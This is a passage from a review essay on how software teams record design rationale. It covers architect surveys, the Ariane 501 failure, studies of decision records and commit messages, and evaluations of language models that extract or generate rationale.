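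These results come from nine people at one firm, with no comparison group. The same researchers introduced the records, spent four weeks at the company while the teams tried the method, and asked whether the records helped. Three months is also too short to test whether ADRs solve the intended problem, which begins when the author leaves or circumstances change. Ahmeti and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the records made new employees less dependent on meetings. They wrote in the 2023 account that the teams would need sustained effort to keep the practice going, and participants were already worried about keeping records up to date.

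### What architects leave out

Teams in a trial write more than usual because somebody has asked them to. Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues (2008) instead asked architects about their ordinary habits in *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2005. They invited their industry contacts and past and current students, and asked them to forward the invitation. Of the 547 people invited, 127 responded, and 81 of those had completed the survey and had enough experience to be included. These 81 had worked in information technology for an average of 17 years, and two thirds lived in Australasia. People who care about design rationale may have been more likely to reply.

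When asked about their overall practice, 63% of respondents said they completely document their design rationale. Similarly, 70% of Al Safwan and Servant's developers said they often record theirs. Taken alone, these figures suggest that unrecorded rationale is hardly a problem.

Tang and colleagues also asked architects about nine kinds of reason. The table gives the percentage who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale from "never" to "always".

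| Kind of reason | Used when deciding | Written down |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on the design | 88% | 83% |
| Assumptions | 64% | 79% |
| Benefits of the design | 85% | 69% |
| Complexity | 70% | 51% |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | 64% | 49% |
| Certainty that the design would work | 85% | 47% |
| Cost | 69% | 46% |
| Certainty that the team could build it | 77% | 40% |
| Weaknesses of the design | 56% | 36% |

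Of the 81 architects, 51 claimed complete documentation but only 29 often wrote down the weaknesses of their designs, so at least 22 made the claim without often recording weaknesses. They may have exaggerated, or may not have thought of weaknesses as part of the rationale. Either way, an architect's statement that she documents her reasons is poor evidence that readers will find the reasons they need.

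Likewise, 65 architects often compared alternative designs before choosing, but only 35 often documented the decisions they discarded. At least 30 therefore often weighed alternatives that a later reader would want to know about, but did not often record the ones they rejected.

Constraints don't fit this pattern. Tang's architects recorded them more than anything else, while Al Safwan and Servant's developers named them among the components they record least. The most likely explanation is that the two groups were writing different documents. An architect drafting a specification begins with the constraints the customer has imposed, but a developer finishing a commit has nothing to prompt her to mention them.

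When Tang and colleagues asked architects why they don't document rationale, 49 of the 81 cited a lack of time or budget. Thirty-four said there were no standards for it, and 24 said they had no suitable tool. Only eight considered it not useful, and four had not been aware of the need. The respondents chose from a list that didn't include fear of criticism, but they could add their own reasons, and one they added was the fear of getting into a long cycle of design review. Lack of time is also an incomplete explanation, because these architects found time to write down constraints and assumptions.

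### Who pays and who benefits

Jonathan Grudin, who studied why software for groups often fails, argued that the person who does the extra work should also benefit from it. Horner and Atwood apply this to design rationale. The designer has to record her reasons when she is busiest, and the benefit goes to a maintainer she may never meet.

This explanation fits all the cases well. Nearly all of Tang's architects thought rationale useful, but most had no time or budget for it, as one would expect if records are valuable but no project funds them. The developer at the Swedish firm said he benefited himself, because he no longer had to remember his decisions. The Rolls-Royce engineers got a tool for solving their own problem and something to bring to a review.

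Rolls-Royce also had a rule that made it harder for engineers to skip writing down their reasons. No one can tell from the published accounts how much of the effect came from the rule and how much from the software, so a company that adopted only one of them might get a much poorer result.

### Structure and interruption

Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall argued in 1999 that formal notations require people to commit to a structure before they know what they think. An engineer with only a vague worry about a valve must decide whether the worry is an issue or an argument against some position, and if she can't, she leaves it out. Horner and Atwood recommend *incremental formalization*, in which designers jot down notes in any form and sort them into a scheme later.

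The trials offer this explanation little support. DRed users had to sort their thoughts into issues, options and arguments, and many kept doing it. Architects in Tang's survey complained about having too few standards, and the Swedish teams asked for a longer template, though people who ask for a template may still abandon it once they have to fill it in every week. The 20 architects who told Tang and colleagues about their tools mostly used office software, diagramming tools and in-house templates, and none used anything like gIBIS. They may have found such tools too rigid, or may never have come across them.

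Interruption is a more serious obstacle. An architect in Sweden said that stopping to document is hard for any team that has to deliver continuously. Horner and Atwood go further, drawing on Donald Schön's view that designers reflect mainly when something surprises them. On this account there is never a good time to record, because a designer sees nothing worth recording during routine work, and when something goes wrong she has plenty to record but all her attention is on fixing it.

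Rolls-Royce is a partial counterexample, because its engineers used DRed precisely when something had gone wrong. They drew the chart to investigate the fault, so it didn't distract them from that work. A developer, however, writes an ADR in addition to making the change, so it always takes time from the next task.

### Blame

Horner and Atwood distinguish between gaps that designers leave in a record by accident and those they leave on purpose. Designers deliberately leave out things that others could hold against them. If a designer writes that she doubted the cooling system but went ahead with it anyway, her critics can quote her. People who get their work done by going around official procedures also have good reason not to record it, and a firm may want to hide its reasoning from competitors.

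Unsurprisingly, nobody in the trials admitted to leaving out a reason to avoid blame. But Tang's table is roughly what we would expect if blame mattered. A written constraint or assumption protects the architect. If the customer promised 200 requests a second and 6,000 arrive, she can point to what she wrote. Assumptions are the only kind of reason that more architects often write down than often use. A written weakness, however, exposes the architect to blame, and so does a written doubt about whether the design will work or whether the team can build it. Those two doubts have the table's largest gaps between use and writing, at 38 and 37 percentage points.

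A more innocent explanation is that specification templates often have a heading for assumptions but seldom one for doubts. Another is that an architect who feels certain may think there is nothing to write. Tang and colleagues suspected a tendency to present good news, which need not be conscious, and proposed further research to find out. Still, a shortage of time alone should have reduced the recording of every kind of reason to a similar degree, and the reduction was uneven.

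In the Rolls-Royce case, compulsory charts for design reviews ensure that a record exists, but the first people to read a chart are also the ones who will judge the design. The engineer therefore has a motive to include the objections she can answer and leave out the one that worries her.

### Knowledge that people cannot write down

In 1985 the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers build up a theory of their program, an understanding of how it relates to the world and how it could sensibly change, and that no documentation can fully convey it. If he was right, even the best-funded recording effort would leave out something essential. Horner and Atwood argue that explaining a choice to a colleague brings out some of a designer's tacit knowledge, the things a designer knows but can't put into words. But it brings out only what bears on the problem they are discussing, which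 may not be what a later reader needs.

They add that people also communicate by staying silent, which Chloe's notes would not have captured. A manager asks anyone who knows a certain programming language to get in touch, and learns from the lack of replies who doesn't. Someone at a meeting says nothing about a plan she dislikes, to avoid a confrontation, and the colleagues who know her understand that she disagrees.

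At Rolls-Royce, engineers with a question preferred to ask a colleague. In a talk covered by Eureka, a speaker gave several reasons, including speed, context, trust, and the way a question changes as people discuss it. A colleague, unlike a file, can ask what the engineer needs to know. But this preference doesn't show that the knowledge couldn't be written down, since people also ask colleagues about things they could look up.

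None of the trials properly tested Naur's claim. A proper test would need a team that had never met the original designers and had only their records. Ahmeti and colleagues concluded that ADRs had eliminated reliance on individuals' memories, but those individuals were still at the company and could answer questions.

### Ariane 501

So far the problem has been unrecorded reasons. Before the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost, engineers had analysed the relevant risk and agreed on what to do, but reviewers outside the project could not tell why they had made that decision.

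Ariane 5 veered off course and exploded on 4 June 1996, less than a minute into its flight. It carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one in use and one as a backup. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. It included a function that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let the team restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Running the function after lift-off served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept this feature so that the two rockets would share software.

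According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the function failed while converting a value related to horizontal velocity from a floating-point number into an integer, a format with a much smaller range. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large for the integer format. The backup unit shut itself down, and the active unit, running the same software, did so 0.05 seconds later. The active unit sent diagnostic information to the main computer, which processed it as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

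The engineers had foreseen this type of error. They had analysed every operation that could cause one and found seven variables at risk. Because they had to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity, they protected the conversions of only four. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that those were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels made this decision together. The reasoning was wrong for the horizontal value, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it.

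A reviewer could see the four protections in the source code, but the board found no reference there to a justification for omitting the other three. It concluded that the assumption, "although agreed, was essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review", because of the large amount of documentation that any industrial project has. The board did not claim that nobody had written the reason down, and it praised the Ariane 5 programme for the completeness and traceability of its documents. But a reviewer had no way to get from the unprotected line of code to the argument for leaving it unprotected.

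A comment beside the code might have helped. "Not protected because the velocity cannot get this high on Ariane 4" would have given a reviewer working on Ariane 5 something definite to check. A reviewer who read only "not protected because of large safety margin" might have been reassured. To discover the mistake, he would have needed the new rocket's trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. A better record was one of several things that might have prevented the accident. The board also pointed out that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault, and that test would have worked without any recorded reasons.

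The board's recommendations cover how justifications are read as much as how they are written. It wanted people from outside the project to review the specifications, code and justification documents, and to consider "the substance of arguments" instead of checking that someone had done a verification. It asked the programme to give justification documents the same attention as code and to find better ways of keeping the two consistent. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also includes a recommendation to identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values that equipment supplies, and to check each against the restrictions on that equipment's use.

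### When writing costs nothing

Language models remove the obstacle that Tang's architects named most often, lack of time, and most of the trouble with structure. A designer can leave untidy notes and, once her thinking has settled, have a model sort them into issues and arguments or under MADR's headings. But the model may also fill in headings she had no thoughts about. If the section for considered options were left blank, readers could at least see that she had listed none.

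The designer doesn't have to be interrupted if her reasons are already in the messages, tickets and code that the model can read. Otherwise, somebody still has to interrupt her work to ask for them.

Having a model write the record doesn't easily remove Grudin's imbalance. Horner and Atwood warned that reducing designers' work often shifts it to the people who read the record, who may be unable to use it because it is incomplete or inaccurate. A designer who writes her own ADR knows which statements are true. If a model writes it and she doesn't check it, the maintainer who depends on it has to check it two years later, with less information than she had.

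The person who approved a design can still be blamed for it when a model writes the record. If she knows that the model will summarise her messages, she may voice her doubts only in person. Tacit knowledge also remains unrecorded, because a model can reconstruct a person's reasons only from what that person put into some readable form. Coding agents that make decisions themselves have no careers to protect, but the reasons they state may still differ from the ones that led to their decisions.

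AI agents are likely to make some problems worse. Because writing an ADR takes effort, a team has to ask whether a decision is worth recording, a question the Swedish developers found hard. A team whose agent writes a page about every change can skip that question, but a maintainer then has to find the page that matters. This can be difficult even in carefully kept records. Horner and Atwood cite a study by Laurent Karsenty in which design documents answered only 41% of engineers' questions about rationale.

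Models can also search, and one with both the Ariane justification documents and the new trajectory might have flagged the horizontal velocity. But someone would have had to supply the trajectory. Without it, a model asked to explain the three unprotected variables could have repeated the engineers' mistake in a clear paragraph about physical limits and safety margins.

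## What repositories show about how much rationale gets written down

Tang and colleagues had to rely on architects' accounts of their own habits, and some of the answers were inconsistent. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying open-source projects, whose files and commit messages anyone can read. They collect a large number of these records, sort them by hand or with a program, and count how many contain a reason.

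Counts like these measure what people did only where it left a public trace. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe's repository were public. A search for decision records would find ADR 7 but miss Chloe's notes and Ben's diagram if the team kept those in a private folder. It would also miss anything the three said over lunch. Such a count gives the same result for a team that argues out every decision in a chat channel and a team that never discusses its decisions.

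### Decision records on GitHub

For *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) searched the public repositories of all GitHub users for Markdown files that contained the word "decision" and had "arch", "adr", "design" or "decision" in their path. They checked the results by hand, removed false positives and duplicates, and were left with 921 repositories that held at least one architecture decision record (ADR). This description of the search comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), which reused the data.

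One study of repositories concluded that adoption of architecture decision records (ADRs) was still low, although more repositories use them every year. About half of the 921 repositories contained one to five records. In projects that used ADRs more systematically, two or more people recorded decisions over a longer period. Most repositories used Nygard's template, which has no heading for rejected options.

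"Low" is hard to interpret. GitHub also holds coursework, personal experiments and copies of other people's projects, where nobody would expect to find decision records. The search would also have missed ADRs kept on a wiki or written in German. According to *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025), Buchgeher and colleagues acknowledged that their results may not hold for companies' private code.

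The finding that half of the repositories have five records or fewer also doesn't show that those projects abandoned ADRs. A project with three ADRs may have given up on them, started last month, or made only three decisions worth recording. Buchgeher and colleagues suggested that these projects had tried ADRs without definitively adopting them. *Context Matters* (2026), a paper on generating ADRs with language models, goes further and infers a high rate of abandonment after a pilot, which a count of files can't establish.

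Many of these projects are tiny. Of the 882 repositories that Su and colleagues could still download, a quarter had about 700 lines of source code or fewer, and the median was about 5,200. Nygard meant ADRs for architecturally significant decisions, and a 700-line program may not involve five of those. The 166 projects that Su and colleagues selected as large and active had 1,838 ADRs, or about 11 each. To show that a project had abandoned ADRs, someone would have to find significant decisions it made after writing its last one.

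Buchgeher's data set dates from January 2022. A few years later, 255 of the 1,235 records that Su and colleagues selected from it were no longer in the same place, because their projects had moved, renamed or deleted them. Old links to those records no longer work, though the contents may still exist under another name.

In *Architecture Decision Records*, Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) examined 5,800 ADRs using a set of 921 repositories from earlier studies. About 3,674 of the ADRs (63%) were marked "accepted" or an equivalent from the start. The researchers concluded that these records bypass the deliberation that ADRs are supposed to capture.

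If they are right, the teams lose part of the benefit of writing ADRs. *Architecture Decision Record* recommends them partly because the writing brings out differences of opinion and forces people to discuss them, which is much less useful to a team that has already decided. But a developer may have proposed the record in a pull request, debated it there with colleagues for weeks, and merged it only once they agreed, so that the file was marked "accepted" from the start. In either case, a reader who has only the file sees a settled decision and an argument for it, which she should treat as a justification unless she can find the discussion elsewhere.

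Santana Junior and colleagues also compared features of the records, such as their length and how often people updated them, with two measures of project quality. These were the number of code smells, which are patterns that often indicate poor design, and the time a project took to resolve issues. Most of the correlations were small. This is weak evidence against ADRs, because their main purpose is to stop a maintainer from making a wrong change years later, and neither measure would show whether ADRs had prevented such changes.

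ADRs also cover only the largest decisions. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for storing structured reasons in commit messages, notes that ADRs don't record the far more numerous small decisions, such as how a particular function should handle errors. If developers write down the reasons for those at all, the commit message is the most obvious place to look.

### Reasons in commit messages

In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied commit messages from five popular Java projects, including OkHttp. They defined a good message as one that explains both what changed and why, which about 93% of the experienced developers they surveyed wanted. They randomly sampled 1,649 messages, removed 52 that covered more than one change, and sorted the remaining 1,597 by hand.

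On average, 56% of the messages explained both what changed and why. Another 28% gave only the change, and 12% gave only the reason. The remaining 65 messages gave neither, and some of those were a single word, such as "Polish". The share of messages explaining both ranged from 42% to 82% across projects.

These figures depend on a generous definition of "why". Tian and colleagues counted a link to an issue or pull request as a reason. They also gave credit to messages such as "fix typo a->an", because they considered the reason obvious. Both choices are sensible for judging whether the developer should have written more, but they make the figures too high as a measure of how often a message contains a reason.

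A second part of the study allows a rough correction. Tian and colleagues examined how 271 of the messages they had credited with both a change and a reason expressed them. In 19 the only reason was a link, and 49 gave no reason because it was obvious. The other 203, or three quarters, gave a reason in words. If the same proportion holds for the whole sample, about 42% of all messages state both a change and a reason in words. Adding the 12% that give only a reason brings the total with a reason in words to at most 54%.

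In the same part of their study, Tian and colleagues classified 252 messages that had already been judged good, excluding 19 that contained only a link. They put 13 of the 252, about 5%, in a category for messages that compare the change with other ways of implementing it. The category wasn't designed to catch rejected options, so the figure is only an indication, but it is consistent with what developers told Al Safwan and Servant, that they seldom record alternatives.

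The figures are probably too high for open-source software in general, because Tian and colleagues chose active projects with many contributors so that they would find enough good messages. They cite an earlier count across more than 23,000 projects, in which 14% of messages were empty and 66% contained only a few words. But counting messages understates how much rationale a project has if developers record their reasons elsewhere, as OkHttp's developers did when they dropped ALPN support. The labels are fairly reliable. Thirty developers from popular Java projects each labelled four of the messages and agreed with the researchers on 102 of the 120.

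The proportion of commits that include rationale can be higher, as in one component of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The component shuts down a program when the computer runs out of memory. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) labelled each sentence of its commit messages from 2005 to 2022 and found some rationale in 98.9% of the commits. Experienced developers gave rationale in about 60% of their sentences.

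Part of the gap between 98.9% and Tian's figures comes from the labelling. Dhaouadi and colleagues counted terse words such as "fix" and "cleanup" as rationale, and they labelled the sentence "Unify it" as containing both a decision and a reason. When they couldn't agree on a sentence, they gave it every label any of them had proposed. They had also picked this component because they expected its messages to contain good justifications.

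Terse wording can't account for 60% of the sentences, though. The kernel project encourages contributors to explain in the commit message why they want a change and how it will affect the kernel. Contributors also send their changes to a mailing list for discussion, so the message may well be their best chance to persuade the list's readers. Like the Rolls-Royce engineers with their design reviews, they benefit from the record within days, as we would expect from Grudin's argument.

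### Premises that the record does not name

A team can record a decision and its reasons but leave out something the decision depends on. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, studied how often this happens in projects that use ADRs heavily. They started from Buchgeher's list and kept repositories that store ADRs as numbered text files in a dedicated directory. On 31 October 2026 they collected 1,060 ADRs from 36 repositories, an average of 29 each. These teams are therefore far more committed to ADRs than most on the list.

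Even so, the researchers' program could not read a status for 283 of the records, or 27%. It classed 572 as accepted and 59 as superseded. Some of the 283 may state their status in a way the program didn't recognise. If a record has no status, the reader has to work out whether the decision is still in force.

Sandulu and colleagues call an earlier decision a *premise* of a later one if reversing the earlier decision would force a review of the later one. Their main example comes from Content Publisher, an application for publishing documents on GOV.UK, the British government's website. GOV.UK's goal was for publishing applications to have no databases of their own and to keep everything in one shared service, the Publishing API. In July 2018 the Content Publisher team decided instead to give the application its own database and synchronise it with the shared service (ADR 2, *Use local datastore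 for publisher workflow*, 2018). The record lists the pros and cons of both options. One reason for the choice was that the team wanted to keep each document's full edit history, which the Publishing API didn't support.

Five months later the team described a scheme for storing that history in ADR 9, *Modelling history* (2018). The application's database keeps a permanent entry for every revision of a document. If GOV.UK returned to a single shared store, the team would have to reconsider this scheme. But ADR 9 never mentions ADR 2, although it cites ADR 3 on a point about translations, so a developer who reversed ADR 2 and searched the other records for its number would not find ADR 9.

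The team probably saw no need to mention the database, because everyone working on Content Publisher in December 2018 knew the application had one, just as everyone at Ana's meeting knew the site had two web servers.

To estimate how common such omissions are, Sandulu and colleagues took 60 ADRs from 23 repositories and paired each with up to 40 earlier records from the same project, giving 1,529 pairs. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, separately judged which of the earlier records were premises and whether the later record referred to them. The models agreed on 61 premises, and for 58 of these they also agreed on whether the later record referred to the premise. In 16 of those 58 cases (28%), it did not.

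The share across all 1,060 ADRs could well be higher, because the researchers chose 40 of their 60 from the 156 that cite an earlier record as a possible premise.

The labels are less reliable than the exact figures might make them seem. Both models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. They were also told to leave out a premise when unsure, so they may have missed some. The researchers ran the task again without one of the worked examples in the instructions, because it involved an unstated premise about technology. The second run produced 57 of the original 61 premises, and the other four were all among the 16 that the later record doesn't mention. Of the 59 premises in the second run, the later record doesn't mention 14, or 24%. The researchers didn't measure how much the labels would vary if they repeated the task with the same instructions.

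A person who had not seen the models' labels checked 32 of the premises and agreed with the models on 30 about whether the later record referred to them. This is reassuring about the distinction between named and unnamed premises, but the person did not check whether the 32 were premises in the first place.

### Recovering unnamed premises

Sandulu and colleagues then tested whether other language models could find the premises. They gave each model a list of earlier records to choose from and masked the ADR numbers so that it couldn't just follow the references. *Precision* (P) is the share of a model's suggestions that match the labels, and *recall* (R) is the share of the labelled premises that it finds. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), so a model can't score well by suggesting everything or almost nothing.

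Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, had a precision of 0.683 and a recall of 0.847, for an F1 of 0.756. The researchers compared it with a simple program that suggests an earlier record if enough of the words in its title also occur in the later one. The program's F1 was 0.466. Two models that the researchers added later, GLM-5.3 and Gemma4-26B, reached 0.799 and 0.796, but the differences from Qwen3.8-27B were too small to be statistically reliable.

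The gap between Qwen3.8-27B and the word-matching program was widest when few of the words in the title appeared in the later record. For 11 of the premises, fewer than half did. Qwen3.8-27B found about eight of these 11 premises on average, and the word-matching program found none.

About a third of Qwen3.8-27B's suggestions were wrong, and most of those were earlier records on the same topic as the later one. A maintainer could probably tolerate this, because checking a suggestion means reading two short files. The scores also warrant caution because they measure agreement with the two Claude models' labels, and the models may have seen the ADRs in training, since they are public.

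A model can recover part of a decision's justification in this way, but not the history of how the decision was made. A suggested link from ADR 9 to ADR 2 would help a maintainer even if nobody was thinking of ADR 2 when writing ADR 9, but an investigator could not use it to determine whether the team had considered the risk that GOV.UK would change course.

### Whether old records decay

People who work on design rationale often say that records go out of date. *Lore* claims that ADRs "routinely go stale" because someone has to maintain them by hand as the code changes.

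Sandulu and colleagues looked for one kind of decay, in which a decision is still marked as accepted after the team has reversed one of its premises. They set a threshold of 20 cases in three repositories before they began, and found two or three cases in total.

They started with 66 superseded ADRs and found six dependent decisions through references in other records. One of the six was stale. For 30 of the 66, they also had the two Claude models look for dependent decisions that didn't mention the superseded ADR. Both models flagged a record in the Meadow project that relied on a storage-key format the team had since replaced, and one model flagged another record.

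The search of those 30 was also limited to ADRs written between the original decision and its replacement, so it would have missed a later record that still relied on the old decision. The two models agreed less well on this task than on finding premises. But if unnamed dependents were equally common among the other 36 reversals, they would add only one or two cases. So when a team marks a decision as superseded, it doesn't seem to leave many outdated records behind.

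This is much narrower than the claim that records go stale, because a reversal enters the count only if somebody recorded it. If Ana's team had moved the login sessions into the cache without writing ADR 31, ADR 7 would still be marked "accepted", and the researchers would have had no reason to look at it. To find such a case, someone has to compare the records with the code. Su and colleagues had language models do this for 980 ADRs. The models did well when the code clearly showed whether the team had followed a decision, and struggled when the answer depended on how the team had set up its servers or on knowledge inside the organisation. The claim in *Lore* may be right about unrecorded changes, and the low count from Sandulu and colleagues is not evidence against it.

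### How rare recorded rationale is

Developers often write down why they changed something. In Tian's five projects, about two thirds of commit messages gave a reason on the generous definition and around half gave one in words, while in the Linux component nearly all did. Developers rarely write down the alternatives, which appear in about one good message in twenty. They also seem to write ADRs rarely, though nobody has counted how many projects make enough significant decisions to need them.

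These studies hardly address whether engineers *maintain* the rationale they record. None of them followed recorded reasons over the years to see whether people corrected those that were no longer true. The closest figures are the 27% of ADRs without a readable status and the two or three stale dependents, and they support different conclusions. The researchers also didn't look inside companies, where Tang's architects and the Rolls-Royce engineers worked. The counts of commit messages date from before coding agents wrote many such messages.

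Finally, all of these counts measure whether a reason is present, not whether it is true. Tian and colleagues would have given full marks to the developer who misstated why she chose heap sort.

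## Tests of language models that write rationale from existing documents

A maintainer who finds no reason in a commit message can ask a language model to search the issues and pull requests for one. If nobody wrote a reason there either, she can ask the model why a team might have made the decision. The two answers can look similar, although the model takes the first from what people wrote and composes the second itself. Researchers have tested models on both tasks, using decisions that people made. Sandulu and colleagues' search for unnamed premises was a narrow case of the same work.

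### What the scores measure

Researchers can grade a reconstructed rationale by measuring its overlap with a human record. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the two texts share, while BERTScore compares the meanings of their words. Researchers can also split both texts into separate reasons and calculate precision and recall, treating the human list as correct. Or they can ask an expert whether each argument is sound, even if it isn't in the human record.

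A developer might use heap sort because she can reuse her old code, but write that she chose it to save memory. A model that gives saving memory as her reason matches her record and gets full marks. If the model instead suggests that she reused old code, it is right, but its overlap and precision scores fall, and an expert would probably call the suggestion speculation.

Overlap, precision and recall therefore measure agreement with what a person wrote, and expert ratings measure how sound or plausible an argument is. A high score is evidence of a faithful account only if the human record was faithful, and none of the researchers below checked whether it was.

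### Where developers left their reasons

Sun and colleagues, who described OkHttp's scattered reasons for dropping ALPN, wanted to know how typical that case was. They gathered the commit messages, issues, pull requests, code reviews and code comments for 63 commits from five Java projects. Two annotators removed material about other changes, labelled the remaining 2,602 sentences and then wrote reference summaries. This took about 83 hours, or more than an hour per commit.

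They looked for nine of the 15 components on Al Safwan and Servant's list. They left out benefits, which they could not reliably tell apart from need, and the five components that a reader can get from version control. They found seven of the nine.

| Component | Commits with it recorded anywhere (of 63) | Commits with it in the commit message |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 61 | 60 |
| Need | 34 | 10 |
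| Alternatives | 9 | 0 |
| Selected alternative | 4 | 0 |
| Validation | 2 | 0 |
| Side effects | 2 | 0 |
| Maturity stage | 1 | 0 |
| Constraints | 0 | 0 |
| Dependency | 0 | 0 |

Commit messages nearly always contain the goal and seldom anything else. People mostly explained the need in issues and pull requests. Of the 20 sentences about alternatives, 12 were in issues, five in pull requests and three in code reviews. Even in the issues that contained some rationale, only about a fifth of the sentences expressed it.

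The annotators found a reason in only 10 of the 63 messages, whereas about half of Tian and colleagues' messages gave one in words, even though the 63 commits come from the same collection. Most of the gap is probably due to definition, since the annotators required an explicit motive and did not accept a description of the situation in which a problem occurs.

For 29 of the commits, the documents did not state a need. Some of those needs may be recorded in chat channels or mailing lists, but even a perfect search would not find the rest. Sun and colleagues did not search those sources because not all the projects had public ones.

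### Argus and ten extracted sentences

Sun and colleagues built Argus to do this searching. It first collects the documents linked to a commit. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then labels each sentence as a goal, a need, an alternative or none of these. The model repeats the labelling three times in total, and Argus keeps the majority result. Finally, the model uses the labelled sentences to write short summaries of the goal, the need and the alternatives.

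The researchers developed the instructions on 13 commits and tested Argus on the other 50. It found 164 of the 176 labels that the annotators had assigned, a recall of 93.2%. It also assigned 155 labels that they had not, so its precision was 51.4%.

For someone reading ten extracted sentences, this means that about five deserve their label. How useful those five are depends on which labels they carry. The last two columns of the table scale the test results down to ten. (A few sentences had two labels, which barely affects the figures.)

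| Label | Precision | Recall | Expected among ten | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 76.6% | 95.5% | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Need | 39.2% | 91.1% | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Alternative | 15.4% | 80.0% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| All | 51.4% | 93.2% | 10 | 5.1 |

About three of the five correct sentences state a goal, which the reader could nearly always have found in the commit message. One or two state a real need. The reader would have to go through about 40 extracted sentences to find one real alternative.

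Precision is so low for alternatives because they are rare. Only ten of the 2,280 sentences in the test documents were alternatives. Argus found eight of them, but it also mislabelled 44 of the other sentences as alternatives, an error rate of less than 2%.

Some of Argus's mistakes would badly mislead a maintainer. In a Spring Boot issue, it labelled a proposal that the team adopted as an "alternative", a term the annotators reserved for options the team did not use. In another case, a developer removed an unnecessary package to tidy some code, but Argus said the change was made because of a bug described in a linked issue, in which debug mode failed to log certain messages. A reader would have little cause to doubt that explanation, because a bug report is a believable motive for a commit.

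These errors carry over into the summaries. Only five of the 50 test commits had any recorded alternatives, but Argus wrote summaries of alternatives for nine commits that had none. Most of its summaries of alternatives therefore described options that nobody had recorded as alternatives to the change.

Sun and colleagues preferred high recall to high precision because the model cannot summarise a sentence it has missed, while a developer can ignore an irrelevant one. That is reasonable if the developer can tell which sentences are irrelevant, but the argument is weaker once the model has blended them into one paragraph.

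Newer models did not solve the problem. With the same instructions, GPT-5.2 had a precision of 42.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 29.4%. Rewriting the instructions to suit each model raised these figures to 52.4% and 32.9%. The researchers suggested that models with stronger reasoning may infer motives that nobody stated, but this is only a guess. Other models may do better, but general coding ability evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will extract only the reasons given in the text.

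### What twelve programmers thought of the summaries

Sun and colleagues also asked Java programmers whether the summaries were useful. The researchers discarded three of the 15 completed surveys, two because the participants had rushed and one because a language model appeared to have written the answers. The other 12 participants each rated the summaries for two or three unfamiliar commits. They agreed in 29 of their 35 ratings that the summary helped them understand the reasons for the change, and in 30 that it could save effort.

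These ratings are impressions, because the researchers did not time the programmers or test what they had understood. They had also recruited the programmers through their own professional contacts. The survey included the commit message, the code change and the summary, but not the issues and pull requests behind the summary. The programmers could therefore judge whether a stated need suited the code, but had little way to tell whether anyone had actually expressed it. Their high ratings show that the summaries were plausible, but are weak evidence that they were right.

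One programmer complained that a rationale did not match its commit. Three asked for links from each summary to its source, one of them because the content might be invented. Argus already stores those links, so a later version could display them.

### Arguments for decisions the model is told about

In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models a problem and the decision that solved it and asked for the rationale, whereas Argus starts from sentences that people wrote. The researchers collected 100 such decisions, 50 from GitHub and 50 from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. All were posted after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

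People had given about two reasons per decision. The five models gave between 4.6 and 5.8 on average, depending on the instructions. They covered 63% to 72% of the people's reasons, but only 24% to 28% of the models' arguments matched a reason people had given. Much of this low precision results from the models giving more arguments than people did. If a model gives more than five arguments where a person gave two, its precision cannot be much above a third, even if it finds both.

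Zhou and colleagues therefore also rated each argument separately. They judged 64% to 69% of the arguments "helpful", meaning correct and relevant but perhaps not the most critical reason for the decision. They could not assess another 4% to 5%, and they considered 2% to 3% misleading. About two thirds of the output was therefore sound argument that the human expert had not offered. This is a good result for someone who wants a justification, but anyone who read the output as a history of the decision would mostly be reading about considerations that nobody had mentioned.

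Half of the human records were advice from Stack Overflow rather than histories of decisions. On that site, one person asks a question and another recommends a design and argues for it. A model that matched such an answer perfectly would reproduce the adviser's argument, which may differ from the asker's reasons for adopting the design.

The quality of the rationale also depended on the instructions. When the researchers asked only for the rationale, just 16% of the texts discussed any weakness of the decision, which is also the kind of reason that the architects Tang studied recorded least. One model wrote that running parts of a program as separate processes would use the computer's resources more efficiently, but left out the overhead of passing data between them. It took that overhead into account when the instructions also asked it to analyse disadvantages. A more elaborate system, in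 which one copy of the model reviewed another's analysis, had the highest recall and the fewest misleading arguments, but needed up to 20 exchanges with the model per rationale.

The models did worst on reasons that came from a project's own circumstances. When one project chose Debian, a version of Linux, as the operating system for its software package, the developers praised Debian's merits but also considered the time people would lose reworking code to move from other versions of Linux. The models typically left out arguments of this second kind. All five models are old now, and a current one would probably not make the mistake about separate processes. It still couldn't take into account how much work a migration would be for a particular team unless somebody had given it that information.

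### Earlier records as a guide to the next one

The missing circumstances may be in the project's other records. An early study by Dhar and colleagues (2024) gave models the context of a single decision and asked them for the decision. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that those models produced relevant decisions but fell short of human performance. *Context Matters* examined what a model gains from reading earlier decisions.

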